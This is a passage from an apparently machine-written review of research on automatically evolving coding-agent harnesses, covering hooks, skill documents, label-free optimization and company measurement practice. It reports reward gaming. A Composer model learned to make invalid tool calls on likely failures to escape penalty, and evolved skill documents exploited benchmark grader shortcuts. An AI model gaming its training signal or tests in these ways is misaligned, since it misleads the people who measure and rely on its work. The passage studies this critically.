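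Finally, Xu ran Claude Code with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, although Anthropic tunes it for its own models. People do use these models with Claude Code, so the comparison has practical value. But matching Claude Code on GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence than matching it on Claude would be. The comparison between Sol and Codex doesn't have this problem, so it is the better one to rely on.

### Why this seed improved and another did not

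Xu's evolved harnesses gained 18.0 points with Sol, 12.6 with GLM-5.3 and 10.3 with GLM-5.3-Flash on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Yike Wang and colleagues had found an average gain of zero on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. Both studies started from a minimal harness with only a bash tool, so their results seem to contradict each other.

The most likely explanation is that one minimal harness was much worse than the other. Xu's seed trailed the production harness on this benchmark by 11 to 18 points, depending on the model. Wang's group used AHE, whose bash-only seed was only about two points behind Codex in the original AHE study. A seed that already handles long outputs and hanging commands doesn't have the failures that are easiest to fix. Those failures were the 49-line seed's main problems on Terminal-Bench. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol fixed them in a single iteration,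 raising the held-out score from 73.6% to 88.5%.

This is an inference that no experiment has tested. The two studies also differ in their models, their editing methods and the number of tasks they learned from. Xu's test used only 29 Terminal-Bench tasks, although each ran three times. Two other results are consistent with the inference. Zeng and colleagues started from mini-SWE-agent and also found almost no average change on Terminal-Bench. In Xu's study, the evolved harness gained little or nothing on the four new benchmarks where the seed rarely overran the model's input limit.

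Running Xu's five iterations starting from mini-SWE-agent or Terminus 2, with the same models and tasks, would test this explanation. If it is right, most of the gain should disappear. A remaining gain of several points would mean that the agents had found something careful human designers had missed.

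## Adding evolved changes to a mature harness

*TransHarness* (Xia et al., December 2026) tested whether evolution can improve a harness that engineers have already refined, since improving a 49-line program does not show that it can. Xia and colleagues added evolved changes to DeepSeek Harness, Qwen Code and ZCode, the coding harnesses that three model developers offer for their own models, and measured the results on two benchmarks that were not used in the evolution.

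### From two runs of one task to a hook

The evidence came from 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, most of them very hard. In public records, other models had solved them only 7% of the time on average. For each pairing of model and harness, the group ran the unmodified agent three times on every task, which produced 300 traces. The method then has six steps:

1. The software finds tasks that the agent solved in one run and failed in another. A model compares the two traces and looks for the decision that separated them. It can decline if it finds no lesson that would apply elsewhere.
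2. The model writes a policy, which consists of a trigger and some guidance. The trigger is code that recognizes a situation during a run. The guidance is a short message about what the agent should re-examine.
3. A second model reviews the policy. One draft told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The revised version told it to fix only the failures that its own change had caused and to report the others.
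4. The software replays the trigger on recorded traces from other tasks. It rejects triggers that fire in both runs of at least 90% of the pairs, and triggers that single out successful runs more often than failed ones.
5. Another model, which does not see the replay results, checks that the traces support the diagnosis and that the guidance does not depend on the solution to the source task. The guidance may call for a correction only after a failed check or because of an explicit requirement.
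6. The group combines the surviving policies and freezes the harness before testing it.

Replaying old traces is cheap, but it shows only when a trigger would fire, not whether the guidance would help.

For Qwen Code, 26 pairs of traces yielded eleven policies that passed the replay, and eight of those also passed the final check. When the harness has cut off a long tool result, one policy reminds the agent to read the rest before concluding that something is missing. The 49-line seed never cuts off output, so it wouldn't need this policy. A mature harness has weaknesses of its own, and some are side effects of protections such as cutting off long results.

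Another policy prompts the agent after its own tests pass. On a DeepSWE task in a codebase called Koota, such a prompt made the agent compare its tests with the requirements. It found a case it had not tested, wrote a test and fixed a caching bug. It then passed all 43 of the task's hidden tests, while the unmodified agent passed 41.

### Twelve small gains

The small harness in the table is mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench. Scores are percentages before and after adding the policies:

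| Benchmark | Model | Small harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5 → 69.0 | 55.8 → 63.7 |
| DeepSWE | GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4 → 67.3 | 60.2 → 61.9 |
| DeepSWE | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2 → 76.4 | 70.8 → 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 85.4 → 86.5 | 86.5 → 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.3 Flash | 77.5 → 82.0 | 82.0 → 83.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.3 → 86.5 | 89.9 → 95.5 |

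All twelve scores rose, by 3.5 points on average, but the individual results are weak. The 95% interval for the gain includes zero for both the configuration with the highest DeepSWE score (−2.4 to 8.8 points) and the one with the highest Terminal-Bench score (−1.1 to 12.4 points).

The twelve results are more convincing together than individually. The group published intervals for four of the gains. If the other eight are about as uncertain, and all twelve are independent, the average gain has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The results share tasks and models, so the true standard error is probably larger, but an average effect of zero still seems unlikely.

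The number of runs is also unclear. The paper describes every score as a mean of three runs, yet all twelve Terminal-Bench scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 89. Each mean of three runs would have only about a one-in-three chance of doing so, so the scores may come from single runs.

Gains averaged 4.0 points in the developers' harnesses and 3.1 in the small ones, so the benefit did not shrink in the more elaborate harnesses. However, the elaborate harnesses were not stronger on DeepSWE, where all three started below mini-SWE-agent. Even after evolution, Qwen Code and ZCode trailed the unmodified mini-SWE-agent with the same model, so their users would have gained more on DeepSWE by switching to it. The best evidence of improvement in a strong harness is therefore DeepSeek Harness's result on Terminal-Bench, where it started at 89.9% and gained the equivalent of five tasks.

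### Breaking fewer successes

Xia and colleagues also compared TransHarness with three other methods, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mini-SWE-agent and the same source traces. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the source tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. The unmodified harness solved 73.2% of the DeepSWE tasks, so by the formula given earlier, a change helps only if the regression rate is less than 0.37 times the recovery rate. The rates below follow from the published counts:

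| Method | DeepSWE score | Recovery rate | Regression rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 47% | 23% | 0.49 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 49% | 18% | 0.36 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 43% | 15% | 0.36 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 48% | 13% | 0.28 |

Rerunning the unmodified harness would give a ratio of about 0.37 on average, so the table provides no evidence that Self-Harness or RRSI had any effect. All four methods recovered a similar share of failures, and many of those recoveries are probably tasks that the agent sometimes solves anyway. The methods differ more in how many successes they broke. Even TransHarness's advantage is small in absolute terms, with 44 recoveries and 33 regressions in 339 pairs of runs. Its gain was 6.2 points in the first repetition, 3.5 in the second and zero in the third.

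The group also tested the rival methods very little. It tried only one Meta-Harness candidate and four RRSI candidates, the latter on ten tasks each. None of the four met RRSI's own acceptance rule, so RRSI would have left the harness unchanged, and the 73.5% comes from a candidate it had rejected.

RRSI looks much better in its own paper. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, a different group, designed it to limit overfitting. Each candidate may contain only a few edits, and the limit falls as the search goes on. A critic removes benchmark-specific edits before testing. A candidate's score must stay within the noise of the best score so far. If the score rises by more than the noise, the relative increase in token cost, Δ*C*, must satisfy

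Δ*C* ≤ β₀ + β₁Δ*S*,

where Δ*S* is the gain in score and the researchers choose the two constants. Parts of the harness that stop helping become candidates for deletion.

With Claude Opus 4.8 and a harness that already managed tools and context, RRSI raised the score on its legal search tasks only from 89.4% to 90.5%. The average on three other benchmarks of professional work rose from 39.7% to 43.6%. Without the restrictions, the legal search score reached 92.8%, but the average on the other benchmarks was only 40.3%. The evolved harness still used 55% more tokens per task than the original, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. In a separate coding run, RRSI evolved the Terminus 2 harness on Terminal-Bench and raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 82.0% to 83.8%, a gain of nine tasks out of 500.

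Meta-Harness can also help in a production harness. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on WorkBuddy-Bench, which covers coding, web and office work. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it raised OpenCode's score from 72.4 to 76.4 but lowered Codex's from 74.5 to 73.3. With the weaker GLM-5, it raised OpenCode's score by 5.5 points and Codex's by 9.8. Whether the method helps therefore depends on both the harness and the model, and a result in one production harness is not a reliable guide to another.

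### Guidance that leaves the decision to the agent

TransHarness's ablations show that a plausible addition can easily lower a harness's score. Delivering the same guidance at the first opportunity, instead of waiting for the trigger, gave a DeepSWE score of 72.6%, slightly below the unmodified harness. Keeping the triggers but replacing each request to re-examine the evidence with a fixed correction gave 65.5%, almost eight points below the unmodified harness. A version with fourteen unreviewed policies, instead of the seven reviewed ones, scored 67.3%.

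A strong agent is usually right, so a hook that dictates its next action will often override a good decision. A hook that only prompts the agent to reconsider mostly just adds some time. The method also limits in code the damage a policy can do. A policy may block a tool call once, but it must allow an identical second attempt. The rule that Sol wrote in Qiankai Xu's experiment ended the task whenever the agent messaged the user, without allowing a second attempt.

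*Harness²* reports a similar result. Its method tailors the harness to each task, using trial runs and a library of past lessons. Without either, the editing model, Claude Opus 4.8, changed OpenCode after reading only the task, and the coding score fell from 73.4 to 63.2. Even a strong model can make a working harness worse if it hasn't seen the agent run.

TransHarness also needed enough source tasks to improve on the unmodified harness, which scored 73.2% on DeepSWE. It scored 69.9% with policies from 25 tasks, 70.8% with 50, 74.3% with 75, and 76.4% with 100. The 50-task version recovered slightly more failures than the 100-task version, but it broke successes in 17.1% of all runs, compared with 9.7%. The group built each version only once and selected policies somewhat differently for the smaller sets, so the number of tasks may not fully explain the differences. Still, a developer with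 traces from only a few dozen tasks should not assume that evolved hooks will help.

### Skill documents in Codex and Claude Code

A skill document is an even smaller intervention, since it adds only text. In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one model edits a document for another model to use. The editing model reads a batch of traces and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements, by default no more than four at a time. SkillOpt keeps the edits only if the score on a separate validation set rises. In the main runs, the final documents were 379 to 1,995 tokens long, after one to four accepted updates.

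The group ran GPT-5.5 inside Codex and Claude Code on five benchmarks. Adding the document raised the average score from 54.0% to 78.8% in Codex and from 57.8% to 76.9% in Claude Code. These gains are large for production harnesses, but about four fifths of the total gain comes from SpreadsheetBench and LiveMath, two benchmarks with known problems.

In Codex, the SpreadsheetBench score rose from 27.5% to 85.0%. One rule in the spreadsheet document SkillOpt produced is to write calculated values instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, this advice nearly doubled a model's score under a faulty grader. On LiveMath, the score rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The learned rule for that benchmark is to prefer a justified option that mentions a stronger result, which closely resembles the shortcut Ding and colleagues found in the benchmark's answer options. Much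 of the gain on both benchmarks may therefore come from learning how the tests work.

On the other three benchmarks, which involve answering questions from searches and documents, the average gain was about eight points in Codex and seven in Claude Code. These gains are still substantial, but both harnesses are built mainly for coding.

Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, tested SkillOpt on the work Claude Code was built for. They turned merged changes from three Kotlin code bases into tasks by undoing each change, and ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Across 69 held-out tasks, SkillOpt's documents raised the number solved by one, while documents from another optimizer, GEPA, raised it from 43 to 51. Neither result is statistically significant, but with 20 to 26 test tasks per code base, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

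Kozyrev and colleagues also describe how much a skill's benefit can depend on the harness. An earlier system, gskill, raised success on two code bases from 55% to 82% and from 24% to 93%, using GPT-5 mini in a cut-down mini-SWE-agent. Without any skill, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks on the first code base and 94.8% on the second. The stronger model explains part of the difference, but gskill's task prompt had only 34 characters, while the standard mini-SWE-agent prompt has 2,369 and explains how to work and submit. Some of what gskill learned was probably advice that its developers had left out of the prompt.

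The documents may have value that these scores don't measure. A maintainer of one code base found that they contained project knowledge nobody had written down before, such as which three files to change when adding a module, along with a good deal of generic advice. On two open issues, Claude Code finished in 6 to 8 minutes with a document and in 15 and 20 minutes without one. Each time comes from a single run.

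Elaborate optimization may not be necessary either. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a coding assistant that edited the document once, without validation, beat four rounds of SkillOpt on two benchmarks. Tsui, Zhang and Yang report in *AGL-SKILL* (2026) that an unguided coding agent with a score to improve outperformed published methods on five benchmarks.

### Why files move more easily than control code

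SkillOpt's documents also carried over between the two products, though unevenly:

| Benchmark | Moved from → to | No document | Moved document | Document written there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Codex → Claude Code | 22.1% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Claude Code → Codex | 27.5% | 71.1% | 85.0% |
| LiveMath | Codex → Claude Code | 40.8% | 42.4% | 56.5% |
| LiveMath | Claude Code → Codex | 35.2% | 48.0% | 78.4% |

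The spreadsheet documents kept at least three quarters of the gain, but the LiveMath documents kept only 10% and 30%. Advice about filling in a spreadsheet applies whatever tools the agent has, especially if the grader stays the same. The reason the LiveMath documents lost most of their gain is less clear.

The move was trivial because both products read skill files. Kozyrev and colleagues report that more than 45 agent tools now support the format. Hooks need a little more adaptation. TransHarness's policies act at certain moments, such as when a session starts, a tool returns a result or the agent tries to finish. Most harnesses have these moments, but a developer has to connect each policy to the right one.

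Rewritten control code is much harder to move. A compaction function written for a 49-line harness depends on that harness's message list. Codex stores its history differently and already compacts it, so a developer would have to replace a working part instead of adding a new one, and repeat the work whenever an update changed the surrounding code. The change would also be harder to undo than adding a skill, which a user can remove by deleting the file.

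However, a document cannot add a time limit to a shell tool whose code lacks one, and code of that kind produced most of the gains in Qiankai Xu's experiment. The changes that matter most in a minimal harness are thus often the hardest to move to a production harness, which usually has them already. Advice is the easiest to move, but it may not be useful in its new setting. In the AHE study, Lin and colleagues also tested a written playbook that another method, ACE, had evolved on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 74.6% of the tasks with the playbook, compared with 75.2% without it, and used 29% more tokens.

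### When two useful mechanisms conflict

An addition can work well by itself and still fail next to something the harness already does. If *S*₀ is the score with neither of two changes, *S*ₐ and *S*ᵦ are the scores with one of them, and *S*ₐᵦ is the score with both, their interaction is

*I* = *S*ₐᵦ − *S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ + *S*₀.

A negative value means that the two together achieve less than expected from their separate gains. The theoretical analysis in *EvolveNet* (2026) gives a similar condition for combining changes, which is that the added change must contribute more than the interaction penalty takes away.

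Duplication is the simplest cause. Kozyrev and colleagues cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents wrote guides to code bases. The guides did not help and raised costs by at least 20%. After the researchers removed the other documentation, the same guides were associated with a 2.7% gain, presumably because they no longer repeated what the agent could read elsewhere.

Mechanisms can also work against each other. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) warns that compressing the history more heavily can save money but weaken later verification. For example, a hook that prompts the agent to check its work against the user's request helps little if compaction has already deleted the request.

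The clearest measurements of interference come from a weak model. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered HotpotQA questions with different combinations of harness components. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with every component switched on. A stronger model might well handle the extra instructions better.

For stronger models, the evidence that components conflict is weaker than it first appears. The separate gains from AHE's memory, tools and middleware add up to 3.8 points more than the full harness gained, but that sum leaves out the evolved system prompt, which lost 2.3 points by itself. Including it cuts the difference to 1.5 points, or about one task. On the hard tasks, memory gained 11.6 points and the other three components each lost some, for a total of −0.1, which is below the full harness's gain of 1.6. Lin and colleagues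 may be right that redundant checks waste the agent's time, but their scores can be explained without a conflict between components, because some components lowered the score on hard tasks by themselves.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, structured tools raised the score by 4.6 points and specialized subagents by 5.9, while context compression lowered it by 4.9. All the components together raised it by 7.4 points, to within about two points of Claude Code. The total gain is less than the sum of the two largest individual gains, but roughly what one would expect after subtracting the loss from compression.

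A developer can find a harmful component by testing it alone, but finding a conflict between two components requires testing four versions of the harness: with both, with neither, and with each one alone. The interaction is calculated from all four scores, so its standard error is twice that of a single score. Based on the variation that Zeng and colleagues measured, running each version once on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would give the interaction a standard error of about six points. Reducing it to 1.5 would take sixteen runs of each version.

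## Improving from real use, where there are no hidden tests

Running four versions of a harness sixteen times each is practical only because a benchmark can reset its tasks and grade them automatically. The developers of Claude Code and Codex see far more tasks than any benchmark contains, but they rarely know for certain which ones the agent solved. Several methods from 2026 try to improve a harness without that knowledge, and a few companies have described how they judge changes to their own products.

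### What a benchmark supplies

Most harness evolution depends on a grader that is usually right. The method in *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It gained 9 to 10 points on three benchmarks, but it needs graded tasks for training, development and testing, and it assumes the tasks are independent of one another. Users' requests don't arrive in this form. The developers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have published more than most about how they test it. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain points out that developers leave much unsaid when they ask an agent for something, so many different solutions can be right.

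A benchmark also lets researchers run the same task again with another harness. This is harder in production, because the user's project has changed by the time a company has a new version to test, and some of the agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

The model may change too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its own model, Composer, as often as every five hours. A developer who measures a harness change over a week may therefore be measuring it on dozens of versions of the model.

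On a benchmark, the agent's only goal is to pass the tests. Users also want it to be fast, cheap and easy to follow, and an edit that improves one of these can make another worse.

### Signals that can replace a grader

Users' behavior is the most direct evidence of whether they got what they wanted. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses. The first, the "keep rate", is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's code base after a fixed time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the agent succeeded. It probably did if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error message. Both measures can mislead, since people keep bad code that they haven't examined and delete good code when their plans change.

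Optimizing for such signals makes them less reliable. Jackson and colleagues trained Composer on users' reactions and at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. This training changed the model's weights, but a proposer that edits a harness to raise the keep rate could cause the same behavior by adding an instruction to ask first.

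Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, already turns feedback into lasting rules. According to Claw Times, it learns from emoji reactions, developers' replies and problems that it missed but human reviewers caught. It disables rules that keep attracting negative feedback. Developers have enabled the feature in more than 110,000 repositories, and it has produced over 44,000 rules. These figures measure adoption, not whether the reviews have improved. Developers may also vote down a correct comment because it is unwelcome.

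Many teams build and test every proposed change automatically, which is called continuous integration. The results are more objective than a user's mood, but they cover only what someone thought to test. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTHE*, work out what such checks can establish. Suppose a harness attempts a repair whenever a check fails, which happens on a share *m* of the tasks. A share π of the flagged results are really wrong. The repair fixes a share *r* of these and ruins a share *u* of the flagged results that were right. If the harness leaves all other tasks alone, the score changes by

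Δ = *m*[π*r* − (1 − π)*u*].

Suppose a check flags 20% of the tasks, and a repair applied to those tasks fixes 30% of the wrong results and ruins 20% of the right ones. If 80% of the flagged results are wrong, the score rises by four percentage points. If only 40% are wrong, the score stays the same.

Some checks never flag correct work. Code that does not compile, for example, is almost always wrong. A repair that acts only on such failures cannot lower the score, but a drop in failures doesn't prove that the score rose. If the share of patches that fail to compile drops from 10% to 2%, the score may have risen by anywhere from zero to eight points, because the repaired patches may compile and still be wrong.

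A company can also release a change to some users first and compare them with the rest. These staged rollouts measure real use, but they expose some users to bad changes and need enough traffic to detect small effects. Their results also depend on how well the company measures outcomes.

The remaining substitute is the agent's own judgment, which costs little and is available for any task. Two of the three methods described next rely on it.

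### Three methods without labels

The three methods differ in what guides the edits:

| | TTHE | RHO | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Traces, errors, visible tests and a model's judgment | The agent's comparison of its own repeated attempts | The harness's source code and checks that it runs |
| Tasks run during the search | The test tasks themselves | Ten past tasks | None |
| Starting harness | Simple loops, including mini-SWE-agent | Codex | DGM's seed, and mini-SWE-agent in one run |
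| Example result | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 55.1% → 67.8% | SWE-Bench Pro: 59% → 78% | 60 SWE-Bench Pro tasks: 60.0% → 85.6% |
| Final measurement | Graded benchmarks | Graded benchmarks | Graded benchmarks |

As the last row shows, only the search worked without labels. The final score required them, so a company using one of these methods on its own users' tasks would need another way to tell whether the method had worked.

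TTHE (Test-Time Harness Evolution) edits the harness while solving the tasks. In the main setup, it runs the current harness on a batch of tasks, then three proposers each revise a copy of the harness over three rounds. A judge picks one version. That version's answers become final, and the next batch starts from it. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fills every role.

The largest gain came on BIRD, where the agent answers questions by writing database queries. The score rose from 12.7% to 48.7% on 50 questions selected because the starting harness had repeatedly missed them, so the gain does not measure improvement on BIRD as a whole. Running the starting harness ten times and taking the most common result reached only 16%, so extra attempts do not explain the gain. In another test, Nie and colleagues evolved a harness on three databases and froze it. The frozen harness correctly answered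 ten of 20 questions about four other databases, compared with two for the starting harness.

The Terminal-Bench result covers all 89 tasks, but each task could receive up to ten attempts, and there was no control for repeated attempts. The result also conflicts with *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, where average scores on the same benchmark fell slightly below the seed's after the tests were removed. The two studies used different models and methods. TTHE also fits the harness to the same tasks used to score it.

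TTHE's judge was a clear weakness. In one BIRD run, the versions it chose solved 25 of the 50 questions, while choosing the best available version for each batch would have solved 32. Some queries from the versions it preferred ran without errors but returned extra columns. An agent can write a better harness and still fail to select it, as Zeng and colleagues also found when their model judge did no better than chance.

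Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, come closer to the situation of a company with a deployed agent. Their method, Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), starts with Codex running GPT-5.5 and a set of traces from past tasks, without information on which attempts succeeded:

1. A model rates the difficulty of the past tasks, and the software selects ten that are hard but different from one another.
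2. The agent attempts each of the ten tasks three more times. It then looks for mistakes within each attempt and for disagreements between attempts.
3. Using these findings, it writes three candidate harnesses, which can add instructions, skills and scripts.
4. Each candidate attempts the ten tasks. The model compares each result with an attempt by the original harness, and the method adopts the candidate with the best average rating if that rating favors it over the original.

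One round of RHO raised the score on 100 held-out SWE-Bench Pro tasks from 59% to 78%, a gain of about three standard errors. The gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks, from 71% to 76% on 59 Terminal-Bench tasks and from 29% to 37% on 100 GAIA2 tasks. Meta-Harness, which had access to test results, reached 62% on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 80% after ten. Those ten rounds used three times as many agent runs as RHO, so the lack of labels made little difference in this case.

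Most of the benefit seems to come from the diagnosis rather than the final choice among candidates. On SWE-Bench Pro, the three candidates averaged 79%, and the one RHO chose scored 78%. On the other two benchmarks, its choice scored two or three points above the average, which could easily be luck. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), which also relies on a model's preference between two outputs, treats each comparison as a noisy signal and accumulates these signals over several rounds.

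RHO's edits on SWE-Bench Pro include a script that finds programming tools installed in unusual places and flags temporary files that don't belong in a patch. The script captures the kind of local facts about the working environment that the proposer failed to record in the experiment by Siqi Yang and colleagues. This is encouraging because companies' projects have plenty of such quirks. But the held-out tasks came from the same benchmark and shared its quirks, and an agent in a well-prepared environment would have less to learn.

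The method has to repeat past tasks, so it cannot be used for work that the agent cannot undo, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. The final measurement on GAIA2 was also less independent than it looks, because the grader used GPT-5.5, the same model as the agent.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE), that runs no tasks during the search. In each generation, a model reads the harness's code, proposes seven improvements and implements each in a separate copy. Scripts check that each copy compiles and has the required parts. The model then reads the copies that pass and combines compatible improvements into one new harness. A last check tests the new harness's tool calls and main loop.

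The group compared ELITE with DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, starting from the same seed and using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three evolution runs:

| Harness | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
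| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used the 60 SWE-Bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, so their scores on that benchmark don't measure performance on unseen tasks. Their gains almost vanished on the other two benchmarks. ELITE had seen none of the tasks and improved on all three. The test sets are small, so the size of its lead is uncertain, but the result fits the evidence that repeated scoring on a few tasks encourages overfitting.

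In a variant, the group tested all seven copies on 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. The SWE-Bench Pro score rose to 91.7%, while the scores on the other benchmarks fell to 70.0% and 62.0%. This was a single run, but it shows the same pattern.

A loop that runs no tasks cannot detect when it makes the agent worse. Ren and colleagues graded one run afterwards and found that the score had dropped twice as it rose overall from 60.0% to 86.7%. In the first generation that led to an accepted harness, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%. Without the simple checks, the final harness averaged 52.0% over the three benchmarks, below the seed's 62.7%.

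ELITE relies on what the model already knows about good harnesses, so it should do best when the starting harness lacks a standard feature. In one case, the shell tool timed out on long outputs and did not report whether a command had failed. Two copies each fixed one problem, and the combined version fixed both, returning all 100,000 lines of a test output. Claude Code would have deliberately truncated that output. Missing features can be found by reading the code, but finding out how much output helps the model requires running tasks.

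ELITE also improved mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and from 70.0% to 78.0% on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. These would be notable gains for a carefully designed harness, but they come from one run, and the starting score on SWE-bench Verified is oddly low. The same harness scored 70.6% on the full benchmark with the much older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The selected tasks may be unusually hard, or the edits may have fixed a fault in the setup.

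### What companies report about their own changes

In the spring of 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse while the model's weights stayed the same. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface had seemed frozen while the model was thinking, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On March 26, a bug began to discard the model's earlier reasoning repeatedly during a session, which made it seem forgetful, as LeadDev reports. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, then removed it four days later because coding quality had suffered. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) puts the loss at 3% on an evaluation.

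Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. A self-improvement loop that relied on the same evaluations might well have accepted the same changes. The short-reply instruction in particular looks like a harmless edit that saves tokens.

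Cursor has published results from controlled experiments on its users. In one from November 2025, two groups used the same model, but only one group had a tool for searching code by meaning. With the tool, code retention was 0.3% higher overall and 2.6% higher in code bases of at least 1,000 files. Users without the tool sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups, according to AI Engineer. The effects are small, but the experiment measured real work and changed only one part of the harness, so it is better evidence about production use than most benchmark gains.

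Other parts of Cursor's account are harder to assess. Heule and Katz write that the company dropped the idea of using a more expensive model to summarize conversations because it made a negligible difference, but they give no figures. They also report that a focused effort cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of ten. Part of this work resembles harness evolution. Every week an agent searches the logs for new problems and opens tickets, and other agents work on fixes. Cursor treats every unexplained error as a harness bug, so the signal is unusually clean. But as Heule and Katz note, error rates don't directly measure whether the agent did a good job.

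In February 2026, Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI published *Harness Engineering*, which shares its title with the source-code study cited earlier. Lopopolo describes how a small team built an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code. In five months the team merged about 1,500 changes and reached roughly a million lines. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the usual time, but it had no comparison project, and Lopopolo gives no defect rates.

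The team improved the tools and documents around Codex, not Codex itself. When the agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex add it. They tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task and filled up with outdated rules. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. They also wrote automatic code checks whose error messages explain how to fix the problem. People made most of the diagnoses, so by Zhou and colleagues' criteria this is closer to ordinary engineering than to self-evolution. Lopopolo warns against assuming the results carry over to other projects without similar investment.

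Some of the team's choices also weaken the signals an automated loop would need. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that this makes sense when agents produce changes faster than people can review them. But a loop that counted the final pass as a success would learn little from such a test.

### Detecting a two-point gain

Suppose a change to a harness raises the success rate by two points, and 10% of tasks have a different outcome with the new version. Then 6% of the tasks turn from failures into successes and 4% turn from successes into failures. If *d* is the share of outcomes that flip and Δ is the net change, a comparison that runs both versions on the same tasks needs about

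*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − Δ²) / Δ²

tasks, again for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With *d* = 0.10 and Δ = 0.02, this gives about 1,950 tasks.

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, of which about nine would flip between pass and fail. For the gain to be statistically significant, at least eight of the nine flips would have to be improvements. Each flip has a 60% chance of being an improvement, so a study of this size would detect a real two-point gain only about 7% of the time.

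The 10% assumption may be optimistic. In the TTHE experiments, the unchanged starting harness solved 49, 46 and 52 of the 89 tasks in three runs. That much variation suggests roughly 20% of outcomes flip between two runs of the same harness, which would double the required number to about 3,900. Researchers can average out random flips by repeating the 89 tasks many times, but they still would not know whether the gain holds on other tasks.

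A product cannot usually handle the same request with both versions, so it has to compare separate groups of sessions. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate *p*, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / Δ²

sessions, or 9,800 if *p* is 50% and Δ is two points. This is five times the number of paired tasks, but a popular product can collect it quickly. Cursor's autocomplete feature alone handles over 400 million requests a day, although agent sessions are surely much rarer.

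The number of sessions needed is higher in practice because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes 20 sessions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 28,000 sessions per group.

Heavy traffic also helps when a change affects only some users. Suppose a new tool adds three points in one session out of ten and does nothing in the rest. The average gain is 0.3 points, and detecting it would take about 436,000 sessions per group. If the company can tell in advance which sessions might benefit, it needs only 4,400 of those per group, which it could collect from about 44,000 sessions per group. Cursor makes this kind of comparison when it gives a separate figure for large code bases.

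More traffic reduces noise but does not correct a misleading measure. With a million sessions, a company could be almost certain that its keep rate had risen by half a percentage point and still not know whether the code was better.

### Outcomes that pass rates omit

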